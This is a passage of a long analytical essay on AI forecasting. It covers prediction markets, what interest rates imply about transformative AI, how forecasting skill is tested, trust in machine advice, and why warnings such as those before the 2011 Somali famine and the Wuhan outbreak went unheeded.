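| Share of wealth in the contract at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

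The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points.

The simulation isolates the cost of waiting, because the traders had equally good information in both cases and Maresca knew the true probability. But it is a poor guide to the size of the bias on a real exchange. All ten traders had strong evidence and nearly agreed, so a few trades were enough to set a sensible price. Maresca left out cautious traders because they rarely bought contracts in pilot runs. Trading also finished before the two years began, so nobody had to hold a contract while its price fell, and nobody could choose one that paid out sooner. Still, the traders' investment more than tripled, which is good reason to expect that interest will draw money into long contracts.

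### When winning the bet is worth nothing

Earning interest doesn't help a trader if the event they bet on makes money worthless or kills them. Economists have examined this problem most closely for forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider two versions. In one, AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and in the other it causes human extinction. They argue that investors who expected either would already have pushed up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. The simplest version of their reasoning is

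r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate and g is economic growth. The term ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, including because they might die, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either way there is less money to lend, so borrowers must pay more. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

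The argument first appeared in a 2023 forum post, *AGI and the EMH*, named for artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis, the view that prices reflect all public information. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 should raise the 30-year real rate from 2.8% to 5.9%, and that a 50% chance by 2027 should have added 13 points. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off or investors were badly wrong, in which case someone betting on higher rates could take a share of about $1 trillion. A rise of three points would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by roughly 60%.

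By March 2026 the rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 years or more. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was still within historical norms and far too low for investors who expected 30% growth soon, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. Even a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would be hard to identify from the rate. In the 2023 model, that chance adds 1.1 points, about as much as the rate rose between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Halperin attributes the rise in rates since the pandemic mostly to monetary policy, but the rate alone cannot separate that effect from a 20% chance of transformative AI.

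### Whether believers could have moved the rate

Commenters on the post objected that prices reflect only the opinions of people with money behind them. One argued that hardly any bond traders had a probability for transformative AI in mind, and that those who did controlled too little money to matter. Another noted that the trading firm Jane Street does not make interest rate bets lasting several years, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Even that sum would be tiny beside the $17 trillion of US government debt then in private hands. A commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that nobody in that market discussed AI-driven growth, and that rates rarely reflect events more than one or two years ahead.

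Chow and colleagues replied that every trader with an edge has noticed something most others have missed, so the objection would rule out betting against any wrong price. They also named believers with plenty of money, such as the fund manager Cathie Wood, who expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son, who had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. Believers could therefore raise capital, but Wood and Son invested it mainly in technology companies, which did little to correct bond prices. Clients might also withdraw their money from a fund that bet against bonds for a decade if it had early losses.

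Unlimited capital would not solve the problem of getting paid. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on imminent transformative AI ties up money until its owner is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. An investor who expects this will spend more now, but one person's spending cannot move interest rates.

A bet that AI will make money worthless can pay off only if other investors come to expect this while money still has value. Suppose a trader knows it will happen in 2035 and bets on higher interest rates in 2026. If most investors become convinced in 2030, rates jump and the trader has five years to spend the profit. If they become convinced a week before, or never, the trader has paid to hold the position for nine years and gained nothing useful. To profit, a trader who correctly forecasts the event must also forecast when others will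 believe it.

Markets survive most disasters, so a trader who forecasts one can still collect. Some people who followed the coronavirus closely in early 2020 bought options that would pay if share prices fell, and they collected within weeks because everyone else soon noticed the pandemic. But foreseeing the pandemic was not enough to predict prices for long. By early 2023 the S&P 500 was about 20% above its level just before the crash.

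Chow and colleagues accept that a trader might never collect, but say this requires both a sudden catastrophe and unusually slow markets. They also suggest borrowing, which works even if nobody else is ever convinced. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5. But lenders limit loans according to the borrower's income and assets, so few people could borrow enough to affect interest rates.

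Their reply is convincing about gradual change. If AI raised growth over ten years, the evidence would persuade other investors while profits were still worth having. The reply is much weaker for a sudden catastrophe, so low interest rates are better evidence against expectations of an economic boom than against a real risk of extinction.

### How bond prices respond to AI news

The argument also assumes that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates, as economic theory usually predicts. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the US, UK, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But these records cover only a few decades, so they contain few independent periods of that length.

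AI could instead lower interest rates if its gains were very unequal. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes another paper by Maresca, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Wealth moves to people who own risky assets, while everyone else expects to have less to spend and wants to save in safe bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how bond investors react to AI news. The latest version (July 2026) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. When Andrews and Farboodi split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved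 their expected date for general AI earlier or later, the falls were statistically significant only when the date moved earlier.

This is evidence that bond investors pay some attention to AI, but it does not show what they expect. In the simplest model, the fall in yields after an average release implies that expected consumption growth fell by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or that the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is an obvious response to faster AI progress. Inequality of the kind Maresca describes could also explain the lower yields, as could stronger government finances, which would make US debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, also casts doubt on the idea that falling yields mean investors expect slower growth.

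The falls in yields passed several tests against chance and did not depend on any one, two or three releases. But if every release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, the 30 together would have lowered them by about 3 points. The 30-year real rate instead rose by more than 1 point over a similar period. Some releases came close together, so their effects overlap, and other forces were pushing rates up. The effect of each release may also have faded.

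### Where the believers put their money

People who expect transformative AI have much more money now than in 2023. Halperin said in March 2026 that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that something like another industrial revolution was coming soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness on that belief.

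Company shares suit these investors better than a bet against bonds because a chip maker's shares can rise as soon as its sales do, even if nobody else accepts a forecast of 30% growth. But share prices are a poor guide to the chance of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues note that these prices cannot reflect the risk of extinction, that the company that builds such AI may not be publicly traded or may earn little from it, and that higher interest rates could lower share prices.

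The belief may still affect interest rates through borrowing. Halperin pointed to a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued to pay for data centres, and said that AI companies' demand for capital was probably already raising rates. People who act on a forecast by building something can therefore move a price without betting on the price.

### What would happen if a policy changed

The forecasts most useful to governments often have no market because some of the outcomes they predict can never be observed. A minister deciding whether to close schools during an epidemic wants to know what will happen under each choice, but only one will be made.

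An exchange can offer a conditional contract, such as "if schools close, will more than 1,000 people die?", and refund traders if schools stay open. Refunds make these contracts unattractive. If the policy has a 10% chance of adoption, a trader with a 10-cent edge on a 50-cent contract can expect to earn 20% if it is adopted and nothing otherwise, or 2% on average. A savings account may pay more over the same period.

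Conditional prices can also mislead even when they are exactly right. Suppose severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely, and the government closes schools in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones. The table shows the chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

| | Schools close | Schools stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 60% | 80% |
| Mild outbreak | 10% | 20% |
| Correct price of a conditional contract | 55% | 26% |
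| Chance if the government always made this choice | 35% | 50% |

Closing schools saves lives in both kinds of outbreak, but the conditional contracts make it look twice as dangerous as keeping them open. Schools usually close when the outbreak is already severe, so the contract prices partly reflect that severity. The minister needs the bottom row, which is a causal forecast. A market cannot settle a bet on that forecast, because nobody observes the same outbreak with schools both open and closed.

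An AI forecaster needs no one to take the other side of a bet, so anyone can ask it a causal question. Alexander explains that a causal forecast is essentially a combination of conditional ones. In this example, the AI would estimate the four chances in the top two rows and average each column, giving severe and mild outbreaks equal weight. Ten yes/no factors would produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. Forecasting all of them would be an absurd request to make of people but only moderately expensive for an AI. The method works only if the forecaster includes the right factors. If it left out outbreak severity, it would reproduce the misleading 55% and 26%.

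The forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. Alexander says at least one company has tried to build causal forecasts from them, but no study has measured how well this works. The models did poorly on the Forecasting Research Institute's test of conditional questions, seemingly because they didn't fully understand what such questions meant. The experts Alexander consulted would not guess whether current models beat an average intelligent person at these questions. The institute is preparing a new benchmark that should make this clearer within months.

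It is also testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect and compare it with the AI's forecast. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the real world. That seems optimistic, because a game has fixed rules and a limited number of relevant factors, while a forecaster advising a minister has to work out which factors matter. If the forecaster gets them wrong, neither a market price nor later events will reveal the mistake, since nobody will see what the other policy would have done.

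## Credibility: how a good forecaster can be told from a lucky one

A forecaster who cannot trade needs other people to believe the forecast before the event, when nobody can check it. Credibility means the reasons people have for believing a forecast. It is different from accuracy and from persuasiveness, which is how much a forecast changes people's minds.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes testing FutureSearch's AI forecaster by asking whether a new project would halve the rate of colds in the US by 2040. It answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. The forecast may be accurate, and the sources make it persuasive, but Alexander can't tell from either how often the system is right about such questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying their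 answers plausibly. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, and a record of past forecasts is the obvious alternative.

### How long a record takes to prove skill

Suppose a forecaster buys contracts at 50 cents and is right 54% of the time, which returns 8% before fees. Over 960 independent questions, someone who guesses gets 480 right on average and has a 5% chance of getting 506 or more. The skilled forecaster gets 518 right on average and has about an 80% chance of reaching 506. So a test that mistakes luck for skill one time in 20, and detects this much skill four times in five, needs about 960 questions. The general formula is

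n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is how often the forecaster is right, and 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% standards. Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of questions.

| How often the forecaster is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 3,860 |
| 54% | 960 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 70% | 37 |

Questions with correlated results provide less evidence of skill than independent ones. If the questions come in groups of ten, such as Senate races on one night, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the 54% forecaster needs about 2,700 questions.

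Investors face the same problem. A fund's t-statistic, which measures how far its return stands out from chance, is its Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach 2, the usual threshold. FutureSearch's paper portfolio earned an excess return of 10.9% in its first year, and its volatility, excluding the part explained by the market, was about 13%. It would need nearly six years of such results to reach the threshold.

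Few AI forecasters will stay the same for six years. Companies replace their models every few months, so a long record mostly describes systems they no longer use. Keeping the old model does not help either. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

The best record in a large field is likely to be partly luck. Metaculus had 274 bots in its summer 2026 round. If none of them had any skill, about 14 would still pass a test that an unskilled bot has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, and the developers of those 14 would be the ones advertising their results.

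Forecasters are even harder to tell apart on rare events. Suppose one gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 3%. A year without a disaster favours the first by only 0.99 to 0.97, so telling them apart to the same standard as before would take more than 250 years of data. A one-off event, such as a particular war or treaty, gives only one observation.

An AI forecaster has the advantage of being able to answer far more questions than a person. ForecastBench asks 500 every two weeks, so a system could answer 960 within a month, although many of them concern related data series. Developers can also backtest a system on thousands of past questions, but it may already know the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to pretend they did not know the outcomes scored 52% differently from models that really did not know.

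Several early claims that AI had matched the best people came from backtests. In one, an AI's raw Brier score on 177 past Metaculus questions was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). It beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd. Another system, AIA Forecaster, narrowly beat the superforecasters' median in a backtest, 0.108 to 0.111. Its developers then tested it on 64 live markets, which they said were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market price's.

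### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Even a long record can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Companies that sell forecasts like to advertise their calibration, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can be well calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing some forecasts at random.

One simple method uses no information about the weather except the record of past forecasts and whether it rained. The forecaster gives only the probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tracks how often it rained after each. If the frequency of rain after some forecast matches that forecast exactly, the forecaster repeats it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring values, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher, because it can't have rained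 too rarely on the 0% days or too often on the 100% days. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. Rain makes the record worse if the forecast was 40% and better if it was 50%, and a dry day does the reverse. If the forecaster picks with the right odds, the errors cannot build up on average, and over time the frequencies settle close to the forecasts.

Calibration has some value even when it comes from a method like this, though it is not evidence of knowledge. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that people who act on calibrated forecasts would not have done better by following some other fixed rule, such as always treating "40%" as 60%.

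Foster and Hart also describe a standard split of the Brier score into calibration and refinement. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Anna and Ben, who forecast the ten mergers, were both perfectly calibrated, so the difference between their scores of 0.21 and 0.12 came entirely from refinement. Foster and Hart's earlier paper, *Calibeating*, argues that the Brier score, not calibration, should be used to identify experts. It shows that anyone can correct a forecaster's calibration without losing the expertise. If events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time, the listener can read "80%" as 60%. Calibration is therefore easy to fake and easy to repair, and the valuable skill is separating likely events from unlikely ones.

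Other tests have the same weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that if a test reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can pass it too, whatever the outcomes. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, specifies that this result applies to tests that reach a verdict in finite time and pass true experts whatever the true probabilities are.

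Pomatto's example shows how easy cheating can be. Suppose a test covers ten yes/no events and passes any forecaster who gave the actual sequence of results a higher probability than coin-flipping would. Coin-flipping gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1 in 1,024. The cheat picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1 in 1,023. This beats coin-flipping on every sequence except the one ruled out, so the cheat passes 99.9% of the time.

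A test can limit lucky passes by requiring forecasters to beat the benchmark by a wide margin. Suppose that to pass, a forecaster must have given the actual results 20 times the probability that the benchmark gave them. If the benchmark is right, no forecaster has more than a one in 20 chance of passing. Sandroni's theorem does not apply because this test fails some true experts, those whose knowledge adds little to the benchmark. Buyers can accept that, since an expert who adds little to a market price or a base rate is not worth much to them. The test can take many questions, though. A forecaster who correctly gives a 54% probability to contracts trading at 50 cents gains about 0.3% on the benchmark per question on average, and needs about 940 questions to pass.

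Pomatto similarly finds that if the tester has a theory of how the events arise, and rejects forecasts that contradict it, the best tests compare the forecaster with a benchmark forecaster who knows only the theory. Most public tournaments already do something like this, because they score everyone on the same questions against a crowd or a panel of professionals. The theorems therefore give more reason to distrust a company's own calibration chart than to distrust a public tournament such as Metaculus.

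### What it costs to believe an outsider

Even after an AI forecaster has passed a good test, an official or fund manager may have reasons to ignore it, because acting on an unusual forecast could damage their own reputation.

In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's model, from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers make the same kind of decision one after another, and employers try to work out which of them are skilled. Skilled managers tend to see the same evidence, so they tend to agree, even when the evidence is misleading. Unskilled managers see only noise.

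Suppose half of all managers are skilled. The skilled managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while each unskilled manager is right half the time at random. The table shows the probability an employer should assign to a manager being skilled, after comparing the manager's result with one colleague's and assuming that both followed their own judgment.

| | Colleague made the same choice | Colleague chose differently |
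|---|---|---|
| Manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| Manager was wrong | 46% | 13% |

A manager whose own signal contradicts a colleague's decision has an even chance of being right. Acting on the signal leads to an average rating of 33%, compared with 56% for copying the colleague. If employers realise that managers copy each other, they learn nothing from agreement and the rating stays at 50%, which is still much better than 33%. The manager therefore copies the colleague and ignores useful information. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

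Fear of blame can also keep officials from acting on a forecast whose source has little credibility. Suppose flood barriers cost a tenth of the damage they prevent, so a town should put them up whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. If the official in charge would be blamed as much for putting up needless barriers because of an unknown AI's forecast as for missing a flood that nobody else foresaw, the official's safest course is to wait until the chance exceeds 50%. A false alarm from a national weather service might bring only a quarter as much blame, and the official would then act above 20%. A 30% forecast would therefore lead the official to put up the barriers if it came from the weather service, but not if it came from the AI.

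The same incentives could later work in favour of AI. Once most officials consult an AI forecaster, an official who ignores it and turns out to be wrong will be wrong alone. That would help good forecasts influence decisions, but it would also spread the AI systems' mistakes, since they tend to agree with each other, as the four agents did at the World Cup.

### How people weigh a machine's advice

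Psychologists have found that people sometimes distrust machine forecasts and sometimes prefer them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five studies in which people chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In a later paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

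Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise it. Someone who starts at 150, hears 170 and moves to 156 has given the advice a weight of 30%. Participants gave identical advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The preference shrank when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

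These results can be reconciled, because most of Logg's participants never saw the algorithm fail, whereas Dietvorst's did. People seem to start with some trust in machines and lose it quickly when they see a machine make a mistake.

This is bad news for AI forecasters, because even good ones often make mistakes, some of which look stupid. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots sometimes misread an open question as already settled and give a near-certain answer, and that one leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because it confused the units. The professionals in Logg's study also look most like the people AI forecasters need to convince.

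Language models differ from the algorithms in these studies because they explain themselves and answer questions. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues studied 991 people who made forecasts with the help of a language model. Some used a GPT-4-Turbo assistant designed to reason like a superforecaster, and others used one designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no forecasts. With one unusual question excluded, the superforecasting assistant raised accuracy by 43% and the overconfident one by 28%. People clearly used the advice, but they did not reject the deliberately flawed assistant.

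Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers when it explains them in its usual style. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Neither study tested forecasts, and political arguments are unlike probabilities. Still, the results suggest that a company could increase trust in its AI forecaster more cheaply by improving the explanations than by improving the forecasts.

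### Whether people will believe AI more than human forecasters

Alexander gives several reasons why people might trust AI forecasters. People often complain that a human forecaster's 11% chance of a candidate winning sounds too precise to be real, but they already expect such precision from machines. Few officials can hire the election forecaster Nate Silver, and explaining who superforecasters are takes a while, but everyone could use the same AI and recognise its name. An AI adviser also doesn't stand to win the user's money, unlike the other traders in a prediction market, some of whom look for ways to exploit the wording of a contract.

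The same features also create problems. AI forecasters sometimes disagree, so an official who wants to ignore one can find another that gives a different forecast. Companies may build political bias into their models, deliberately or through the training data, and governments may require it. Harford is not much reassured by the prospect of highly accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control, because people often use predictions to shape the future as well as describe it.

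The low cost of AI forecasts also makes it easy to ask repeatedly and report only the answer that suits you. Suppose an AI's answers to slightly different wordings of a question vary around 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Someone who asks five times and picks the highest answer will report about 36% on average. At $8 a question, that costs $40, whereas few people would pay five teams of superforecasters. An audience can guard against this by insisting that the questioner fix the wording and the forecaster in advance, but only if it knows to ask for this.

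Alexander suggests that prediction markets could settle disagreements between AIs, since the one that wins money from the others is the one to believe. This would work for questions with busy markets, but not for questions with small markets, where a few lucky trades can produce most of the profit, or for causal questions, which no market can settle.

Harford adds that people who type a question into an AI miss the experience of a scenario exercise, where experts and decision-makers think through together what might happen. They also miss the chance to form their own reasons for believing the answer, and those reasons may matter more to an official than any published score.

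Alexander's own behaviour is a good test because he is very sympathetic to AI forecasting. He asked two systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen 2.2%. His movement had recently committed much of its money and energy to this goal. He admitted to an "uh oh" moment but set the forecasts aside, reasoning that these systems are not good at predicting such unusual events. He also conceded that this looked bad, since he was criticising others for doing the same.

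Events are unlikely to settle the matter. Suppose Alexander had thought the chance was 20%. If no treaty is signed, that result favours FutureSearch over him by only 0.99 to 0.80, which is hardly any evidence. A treaty would favour him by 20 to 1. So someone can reject low forecasts about their favourite projects for years without looking unreasonable.

### The record on AI progress

Alexander noted that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, and the record supports him.

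In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved, including four on AI's scores in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The misses on the four AI questions probably count as one mistake about the speed of AI progress.

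Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI appears to have solved one in September, although formal validation could take several years.

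Forecasters also underestimated AI forecasting. Good Judgment reports that in a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. Matching superforecasters is not the same as beating them, but extending the trend had pointed to November 2026.

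Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also underestimated progress. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he had hedged between the faster trend and a return to the slower one.

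Consistent error in one direction is a good reason to discount a forecaster, but only on the kind of question where the error occurs. AI forecasters seem to share this fault with people. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

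People who expected much faster progress have been wrong as well. The scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating its own development within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability inside the companies that build it. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's own data and 41 times those in Google's. But in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up its own development far sooner than they had expected, and they moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027.

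The record therefore gives Alexander less support than he needs, because it concerns what AI can do and a treaty depends on what two governments will do. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people who predicted AI's capabilities well have a much worse record on politics, geopolitics and culture. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, most of the technical predictions came true but most of the political ones did not. On a question about diplomacy, a forecaster who understands AI has no obvious advantage over one with a good record on geopolitics. Alexander's other argument, that the treaty is too unusual for these systems to judge, is stronger.

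Forecasters have no relevant track record on some of the most important questions. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other disasters by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters tended to give neither higher nor lower estimates than inaccurate ones, so an official can learn almost nothing from their scores so far about whom to believe about 2100.

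## Mandate: who is entitled to act on a forecast

Officials can believe a forecast, have the money to act on it and still do nothing because acting is not their job. A mandate, or recognised authority to act, often but not always comes with a duty to act. A rich country is allowed to send food to a poor one where forecasters expect a famine, but it faces no legal penalty for waiting.

Suppose an AI forecaster gives an 80% chance that a river will flood a valley within ten days, and everyone concerned believes it. The one gate that could divert the water belongs to a power company whose licence covers only electricity. If its engineers open the gate and the water ruins crops elsewhere, the company must pay for the damage. If they leave it shut, nobody can hold them responsible for the flood. The valley's mayors have money for sandbags but no power over the gate, so it stays shut and the valley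 floods. A more accurate forecast would not have helped, because nobody had both the authority to open the gate and a reason to fear leaving it shut.

Real cases are messier because several things are usually missing at once, such as belief, authority, money, or will. Will here means that the people in charge care more about preventing the harm than about their other aims. One way to sort out these cases is to ask which missing thing would have changed the outcome if someone had supplied it.

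### The Somali famine of 2011

In 2011 a famine in southern Somalia killed about 258,000 people. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) had begun warning of a food crisis almost a year earlier, in August 2010. The network, which the US government funds, forecast poor rains and said herding families in south and central Somalia were likely to go very hungry (Center for Global Development, *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy*, 2011). The table compares the warnings with the response, using dates from FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), the nutrition network ENN, and Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* (2013).

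| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET forecasts poor rains | The agencies coordinating food aid for Somalia hold no meetings for the rest of the year |
| November 2010 | The UN appeals for money, and the president of the Puntland region declares a drought emergency | Donors give somewhat more to the Horn of Africa |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET warns specifically of famine | The food aid group, which met twice in January and February, does not meet again until just before July's declaration |
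| July 2011 | The UN declares a famine | Donors increase funding drastically |

The worst of the deaths had probably already happened by the time of the declaration, according to *Facing famine*.

Disbelief in the forecast explains little of the delay. Some other warning systems issued less severe warnings than FEWS NET, which may have made at least one major donor hesitate, but Bailey thinks officials mostly used the disagreement as an excuse. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, report that aid agencies held back from asking for more money because they expected donors to refuse for political reasons. This suggests that doubt about the forecast was not what stopped them.

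One organisation, the UN's World Food Programme, did have a formal duty to act. The UN had named it the "provider of last resort" for food in Somalia, which obliged it to do its utmost to ensure an adequate response. But it had left the south in January 2010 after attacks on its staff, and al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled the area, then banned it from returning. It kept the title for the next year and a half, and no other organisation took over the duty. Aid workers who could still get in risked prosecution under US law for working in territory held by al-Shabaab, which the US had listed as a terrorist organisation.

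Donors had money but withheld it. Funding for southern Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, as the US withdrew support to keep aid from reaching al-Shabaab. Bailey adds that officials in donor governments risked their careers if they funded a response to a crisis that never came, but risked nothing by waiting. Each donor could also hope that another would pay first.

Forecasts alone do not explain the next year's response. In early 2012 donors gave quickly to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, although FEWS NET expected hunger there to get no worse than the third of five official levels of severity. Parts of the Horn of Africa were at the fourth level and received less attention. Bailey thinks donors' and agencies' desire to show that they had learned from Somalia mattered at least as much as the warnings.

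The main thing missing in 2011 was therefore the will to act, along with lawful and safe access to the people at risk. Bailey pointed out in 2012 that governments had responded to earlier failures by investing in better warning systems, and he expected better technology only to widen the gap between warning and action. An AI forecaster that had predicted the famine in May 2010 would probably have added three months of warning that went unused.

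### BlueDot's alert about Wuhan

The Toronto company BlueDot uses AI to scan about 100,000 articles a day in 65 languages for signs of disease outbreaks. On the morning of 31 December 2019 it found a Chinese report of 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and its staff warned the company's clients the same day. CTV News reports that this was nearly a week before the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control warned the public. HealthMap, an AI system at Boston Children's Hospital, had issued a warning a day before BlueDot, according to Fortune (2020).

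According to the timeline in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December, the same day as BlueDot. This does not support the common account that a machine knew before the authorities did. WHO learned of it by three separate routes, including a machine translation of a Chinese news report that its own monitoring system picked up. WHO alerted every government on 5 January, so BlueDot's clients had a lead of about five days.

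The recipients of BlueDot's warning about the Wuhan outbreak could do little with it. The National lists them as health workers in Canada and the US, clients in South-East Asia and some airlines. A doctor could ask patients about recent travel, and an airline could reconsider its flights to Wuhan, but none of them could close a border or order mass testing. BlueDot used airline data to predict where the disease would spread next, but it did not forecast a pandemic, and its founder has said that nobody there knew how serious the outbreak would become.

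Governments, which had the authority to act, lost far more than five days. On 30 January WHO declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments took serious action only in March, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response calls February 2020 "a lost month". The panel says that many governments did not appreciate the threat, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. So governments lacked both the will to act and a belief about how bad the outbreak would be, which no early alert supplied.

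WHO had a mandate to warn but no power to make governments respond. The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that responses worked best where it was clear who had the authority to decide. The reviewers already knew which countries had done well, which weakens this evidence. Several of the successful countries had also built clear chains of command after the 2003 SARS epidemic, so they had experience as well as authority.

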